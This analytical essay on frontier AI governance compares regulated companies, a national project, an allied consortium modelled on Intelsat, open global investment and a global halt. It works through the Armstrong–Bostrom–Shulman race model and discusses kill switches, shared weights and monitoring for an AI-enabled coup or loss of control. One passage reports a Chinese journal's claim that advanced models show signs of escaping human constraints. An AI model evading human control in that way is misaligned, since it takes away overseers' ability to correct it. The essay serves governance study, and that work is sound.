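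The White House has asked for similar arrangements across the industry. Amodei describes its *Accord on Super Intelligence* as advocating steps like embedded evaluators, which is weaker than legally requiring them. Under a voluntary accord, companies can choose their evaluators and negotiate how much access to give them, so careless companies could pick lenient evaluators or give them little access.

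### Who controls the companies, and what investors want

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company, while Microsoft owns 27%, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. The Foundation nevertheless controls the company under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. *OpenAI Report Card*, by a group of critics, argues that this control means little because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, which has to satisfy investors.

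The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who leads the committee that can halt OpenAI's releases, and Paul Christiano, whom Yudkowsky once considered a possible leader of an adequate project. Christiano joined the board on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second independent director. His appointment brings expertise in alignment to the board, but the other nine directors can still outvote him and Kolter.

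Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its mission ahead of profit, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust helps to choose them. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this arrangement weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. It also reports that Anthropic used severance agreements that barred former staff from criticising it, and ended the practice only after a public outcry over similar agreements at OpenAI. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, has answered to stock market investors for two decades.

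The Future of Life Institute notes that between 2024 and 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gradually reversed their bans on military uses and began to seek defence partnerships. The companies may have good reasons for this, but the change shows how easily they can rewrite their rules about who may use their AI and for what.

In the prospectus for its stock market listing on 19 November, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. Investors had also heard about a potential market of more than $30 trillion, a figure that *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) cites as a reason not to let the industry regulate itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and points out that Amodei's own company was winning the race.

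The shares fell below their $83 offer price within a week. When Amodei announced the delay and the waiting period on 30 November, they rose by 7% or 8%. This suggests that investors did not expect a six-week delay to cost much, but it does not prove that they like caution, because a major stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy. A delay that lost major customers to OpenAI would put far more pressure on the company, and nobody has yet seen how its directors would respond.

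OpenAI has the same problem and is preparing for its own listing. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, spent part of the spring in court over whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman denied this and defended the for-profit structure as the only way to raise enough money. If he is right about the money, any project that needs to be at the frontier will face similar pressure unless a government or a very patient donor funds the project.

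### Other developers

Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's index, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. Musk supported Amodei's call to control the pace of frontier AI development. But he said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would limit misuse but would not affect an intelligence explosion inside the companies.

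DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese developers, also received a failing grade. It and several of its Chinese competitors publish the weights of their models, which makes the models easier for outsiders to study than most American ones and spreads the benefits widely. But once a model is published, anyone can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it, so a developer that publishes the weights of its strongest models cannot pass the security test or keep a lead. These companies are also behind the American leaders. They could pass more of the tests if they kept their most dangerous models private, but outsiders would then need the same access that METR has at Anthropic to study those models.

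Two smaller projects started with safety as their purpose. Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's alignment team with Leike, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company planned to make a safe superintelligence its first and only product, so that it would not have to compete on chatbots. It has published little about its research, which protects its ideas but gives outsiders almost nothing to judge. Its plan also delays learning from what goes wrong when weaker systems are released.

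Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, in 2025. It is developing what he calls a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own, and could check whether another AI's proposed action was dangerous. LawZero has less commercial pressure than any of the companies and the clearest commitment to the public good. But it started with about $30 million, far too little to compete at the frontier. Its best chance of protecting people is for the larger companies to use its methods.

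### Does a careful company at the frontier do more good than harm?

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI progress, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision to drop the promise to pause, and had counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

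The first accusation is hard to dispute, since Amodei himself says that Anthropic's models are starting to help build their successors. It applies equally to OpenAI, whose chief scientist says much the same about his company. The main disagreement is over whether the world would be safer if Anthropic left the race.

Amodei argues in Anthropic's defence that a successful and careful company leads others to be more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest. Other companies can also copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes. He opposes stopping because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

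Some evidence supports this. Altman agreed to embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic proposed them. Policies like Anthropic's first one also became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI. But a respected company that drops a pledge also makes it easier for others to drop theirs.

*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a deliberately one-sided critique, argues that the company's founders sped up AI twice, first by helping OpenAI rapidly scale up its GPT models and then by starting a competitor. It finds no advance in safety that makes up for the lost time. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a narrower objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He points out that Amodei admits the race to the top also works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front, so Anthropic could set an example from second place without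 pushing the frontier.

A small calculation helps to show what the two sides would have to establish. Suppose that without the careful company, the first dangerously powerful AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the company joins, it has a one-in-three chance of building that AI first, and its own version would carry a risk of only 10%. The total risk is then:

1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × r

Here r is the risk from the AI of the careful company's rivals. If r stays at 30%, the total risk falls to 23%. If the rivals copy the company's methods and r falls to 25%, the total is 20%. But if the extra competition makes the rivals hurry and r rises above 40%, the world would have been safer without the careful company. If the race makes the careful company careless too, and its own risk rises to 20%, that limit drops to 35%.

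Nobody has measured r, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing that it has fallen. Whether Anthropic should have entered the race is a different question from whether it should leave now, because leaving would not undo the progress it has already caused, and the remaining companies could hire its researchers and buy its chips. A merger or an agreed slowdown would avoid much of that problem, but of these companies' promises, only OpenAI's charter clause comes close to committing anyone to either.

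## Would a government or international project be safer?

No company passes all six tests, so some writers want governments to do more. Governments could regulate several companies, run one national project, share a project with allies, or agree with rivals to halt development. They can force careless developers to slow down and protect a model's weights better than most companies can. But a single project would give more power to fewer people, and a rival state might respond by speeding up its own AI development.

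### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

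A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill usually decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

Suppose the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win, so it gains d × s × e/µ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and its AI is now more dangerous in those, which costs it d/n. The gain and the cost are equal when:

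s = µ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When µ is 2 and e is 1, two teams each choose a safety level, s, of 1, so there is no risk of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.4, so the risk is 60%. With five teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

Now suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to s − Δ to catch up. Overtaking would give the runner-up an expected payoff of s − Δ, and letting the leader win would give it s × (1 − e), so it has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e. If e is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% risk of disaster, while one that is a full point ahead can be completely safe.

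With µ at 2, the risks are:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous here because it lets teams see when taking risks would help them. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to win, and so will a leader that knows a rival is close behind. Adding teams can reduce the danger, though. If µ is 10, e is 1 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

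OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the close race in the table's last row, since they are nearly level and can test each other's public models. But this is not a good argument for complete secrecy, which Armstrong and colleagues point out can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Their model also covers only knowledge of capability, and rivals might slow down if they learned that their AI systems were dangerous. It leaves out regulators too, and companies could report their capabilities to a regulator without telling one another.

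### Should Western projects merge?

A merger reduces the number of teams and can widen the lead. Suppose the three best teams have capabilities of 1.5, 1.4 and 0.9, everyone knows this, and e is 1. The leader is 0.1 ahead, so the risk of disaster is 90%. If the top two merge and keep a capability of 1.5, the new project is 0.6 ahead and the risk falls to 40%. But if the third team is in another country, and that country's government responds by pooling projects to reach a capability of 1.3, the lead shrinks to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

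Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a merger would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project could still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies even without a merger. Competition also has some benefits, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

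The effect on the West's lead over China is harder to predict. A project with all the West's chips might move faster and gain enough of a lead to pause later. But it would also be more bureaucratic, and China might respond by pooling its own projects or even blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Pausing might also become politically harder. If a government had created the project to beat China, its leaders would struggle to justify stopping when they were close to succeeding.

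A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would also be a more valuable target, so attacks would probably be more serious and start earlier. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to protect model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which would have the skill to steal them and a stronger motive to try. Governments could also require strong security at several separate companies without merging them.

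The main objection to a merger is that it concentrates power. When there are several projects, experts at one can expose abuses at another, and competition gives each a reason to sell its best AI widely. A single project would lack both pressures. It would also be closer to the government, because the president would no longer have to divide attention among several companies. This would make an AI-enabled coup easier. Lawmakers could write safeguards into the project's charter, but Forethought has seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring them.

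Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good. That judgement depends partly on the chance that misalignment causes a catastrophe, which the note puts below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% might accept a much greater concentration of power in return for a longer lead.

One view is that good design matters more than the number of projects. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models almost as good as its best with companies that compete to adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could keep developing AI but need a central body's approval before training much stronger models.

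A more drastic rule would make the leader sell rivals the weights of any model that used less than a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. This would make it harder for one project to dominate the rest. But in the race model, a smaller gap gives the leader more reason to take fewer precautions, so the rule would be safe only if a regulator also set minimum precautions.

### A laboratory like CERN

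European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. More than 20 member states now fund it publicly, according to Chatham House. Each appoints a scientist and a political representative to CERN's governing body, and a treaty secures its long-term funding, as Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* explains.

"CERN for AI" has several meanings. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a developer of civilian AI that would pool many countries' resources and eventually lead the field. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European version, starting with EU countries, nearby states, and trusted partners such as Canada. Expert boards would advise it, but its member countries would have the final say. Some members would have more access than others, to protect sensitive technology. *A Blueprint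 for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) urges "bridge powers", countries that don't want to depend on the United States or China, to pool their efforts before it is too late.

A new laboratory would start far behind the American companies. Unless those companies joined it, it would add another team to the race and would have no lead that let it slow down for safety work. CERN's openness is also a poor fit for frontier AI. Scientists come to CERN temporarily and take what they learn home, which is one of its great benefits to members. At an AI project, the same practice would spread the project's most valuable secrets. A shared laboratory would be more useful for safety research that it could publish, or for testing other projects' models.

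### A consortium like Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes an international consortium that gave its strongest member most of the power. Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. When the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed an interim agreement in 1964, the US received 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

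For fourteen kinds of important decision, the US also needed the support of members with 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent by 1969. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped the US share at 40%.

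Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model to AI. The nine founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the chip supply chain. China could join later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build its AI.

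The US would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15%. Countries that obeyed its limits on training would share 10%, and other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Governments would vote in proportion to their shares, and companies would have no vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the US could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI, what limits apply to its aims, and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

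The two-thirds voting rule might not constrain the US. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares didn't count, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could meet the requirement alone. It would still need six of the nine founders to agree, so any four could block a decision.

The design also gives the founders physical control in case the US breaks the agreement. Half the data centres would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to cooperate to unlock them. But starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions. In a fast takeoff, the project could train a dangerous model before anyone voted on deploying it, unless its safety policy, which needs a two-thirds vote, also covered training.

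Members would agree not to train models with more than 10^27 operations outside the project without its approval. Other countries that kept to the limit would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade. The limit seems too high, because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than a tenth of that amount, so a rival could match them without breaking the rule. The project could lower the limit, and would probably have to do so immediately.

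The plan would also speed up AI at first, because the project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would attempt alone. The aim is to gain a lead long enough to allow pauses later, but speeding up is a large risk, and the benefit depends on the project actually pausing.

### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AI development to companies but letting people and governments all over the world own shares in them. In one version, governments help a single listed company get ahead and buy its competitors. Foreign states can invest too, perhaps up to 20% each. The US government can block unsafe models and products but promises not to seize the company. The company spreads its data centres across several countries, so the US would have more to lose by breaking that promise.

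In a discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom says the model creates a "dual veto", because a plan needs the support of both the company and its host government, while a state-run project needs only the government's. Rivals may also have less reason to race if they share in the company's profits.

Bostrom argues that this is fairer than nationalisation, since a purely American project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. But the richest 1% own almost half the world's wealth, and owning shares does not always bring control. He suggests that some shares could carry one vote, others ten, and others 1,000, with the 1,000-vote shares going to key parties such as founders. If a company had 90 million, 9 million and 1 million of these shares respectively, the 1,000-vote shares would make up 1% of the total but carry about 85% of the votes. Bostrom gives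 these figures only as an illustration, and would like votes to be widely spread too.

A commenter objected that the plan would legitimise enormous gains for founders who had increased the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom replied that governments could tax those gains, and that people had invested under existing rules. A more practical worry is that the plan does nothing to make investors patient. If shareholders worldwide expected a fortune from AGI, a long pause would upset more of them, including the governments that were supposed to press for caution.

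### An off switch and a global halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's technical governance team, develops the institute's idea of an off switch for AI. It argues that even a government that doubts a halt is necessary might want to be able to order one. The team rates an American national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and a lasting bad regime. It rates a halt as low-risk for loss of control and war, and medium-risk for a lasting bad regime. These ratings are the judgements of people who already favour a halt.

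Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out how a halt would work. The US and China would lead a coalition through an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. Both would check compliance with their own intelligence services as well as through shared inspections. The main rules are:

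- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites.
- Nobody may do research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.

The limit on chips follows from the limits on training. If 30,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10^24. But they could reach 10^22 in under three weeks, so a small group could still do some training that required approval without getting it.

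The ban on research is the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues dislike it too but see no alternative, because better methods would let developers do more with less compute. They estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 operations would match one of today's 10^24-operation runs in a little over four years, or in only two and a half at the faster recent pace. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, so the coalition would interview them and protect whistleblowers.

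If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the coalition would start with diplomacy, sanctions and controls on chip exports. It could then take stronger action to disrupt the country's AI project, much as states have done to stop weapons programmes. The halt could last decades, because it would continue until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence.

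A partial pause would cause a much shorter delay than a halt enforced worldwide. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

AI progress in 2026 has made the plan harder to carry out. It was meant to begin before AI could do much of the work of building better AI. After that point, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. At Anthropic, AI already does about a quarter of research and development with only high-level human supervision. A halt that began now would need monitors who could tell whether a data centre was answering customers' questions or doing forbidden research, which is harder and more intrusive than counting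 chips.

A long halt would also prevent the protective uses that need stronger AI. Existing models could still repair software and help with safety research, but people would have to do more of the work.

### The four structures on the six tests

| Test | Several regulated companies | One national project | A project shared by allies | A global halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that its AI is safe | A regulator can require the same tests from everyone | Fewer independent experts look for faults | Several governments can examine it | Less evidence needed, as nobody trains stronger models |
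| Usable lead | Short, unless the law slows everyone | Longer, unless rivals merge too | Potentially the longest, with control of chip supplies | Unnecessary while everyone complies |
| Security against theft | Depends on the weakest company | State protection, but a bigger target | More countries hold secrets | Few new weights to steal, but inspections could leak methods |
| Able and willing to stop | A regulator can order it | The government can, but may have promised to win | Founders can use kill switches | Already stopped, but members may quit |
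| Aims that serve everyone | Investors expect profits | One country comes first | Members come first, though others get a share | Everyone is safer, but benefits arrive later |
| Outside checks with force | Possible, if the regulator is independent | Weak, since the government checks itself | Members can block one another | Strong, since rivals inspect each other |

The national project does worst on the last two tests, where failures are the hardest to fix later. The shared project does better on both, but only if the other founders are willing to use their powers against the United States. Regulated companies can do fairly well if the law is strong, though the law would have to cover foreign rivals or leave a wide enough margin for them. A halt does best as long as it holds, but a single hidden project could undo it.

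### Where governments stand

President Trump's position on AI risk shifted several times in the autumn of 2026. In September he called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 4 October he created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). A month later he was open to guardrails if they did not leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The task force could help coordinate an emergency response, but it is unlikely to impose strict limits while the president opposes them.

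China has moved towards regulation. On 3 November its economic planning agency promised to speed up work on AI laws and safety standards that cover every stage of a system's life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival and that the most advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints. A joint slowdown is possible only if both countries believe in the danger. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but it is some evidence that people close to China's leadership believe in it.

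Neither government can tell with much confidence how near a takeoff is. Sarma and colleagues found that leading companies do not systematically report how much of their research AI does or how much computing power they give it. Chan and colleagues want governments to require such reports, and to consider having independent experts examine models before companies use them internally. US nuclear regulators already do something similar by stationing inspectors at power plants.

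They also suggest ways to control the pace once a takeoff begins. Governments could limit how much AI improves in a given period, arrange with data centres to pause automated research in an emergency, and require the riskiest systems to run on isolated networks. To reduce the danger of war, states could share incident reports, rehearse a crisis together and announce in advance how they would respond to a rival's intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except its favourite.

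### What could be ready in time

The earlier forecasts for automated AI research point to late 2027 or mid-2028, so governments may have between one and two years to prepare.

Regulated companies could be ready soonest, because the companies, their models and some outside evaluators already exist. Congress would still have to pass a law that the president accepts. Bostrom's plan also builds on existing companies, and Anthropic's stock market listing has already brought one leading company closer to what the plan describes. But the promises not to seize a company would take longer to make believable.

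A national project could begin quickly if the government hired the existing companies. Screening thousands of staff and securing data centres against the most capable states would take longer. If the government skipped those steps, the project would concentrate power without providing the security meant to justify it.

An alliance that formed at Intelsat's pace would probably come too late. The US passed the law that led to Intelsat in 1962 and needed two years to reach even an interim agreement, even though it had a clear technical lead and willing partners. At that pace, talks that began now would end in late 2028. A serious accident could speed them up, but only if officials had a draft ready. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes an emergency plan in which the US would pause frontier development for a month when AI crossed an agreed threshold, and call other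 countries together to draft treaties. In a fast takeoff, though, a rival that did not pause could get far ahead in that month.

A full halt is the least likely to be ready, since the US and China would have to agree on it and then find most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and steps to build trust. Some of the early work would help under any of the four structures. Governments could list the large data centres, place inspectors in them and practise shutting down a training run before deciding who should build the most powerful AI.
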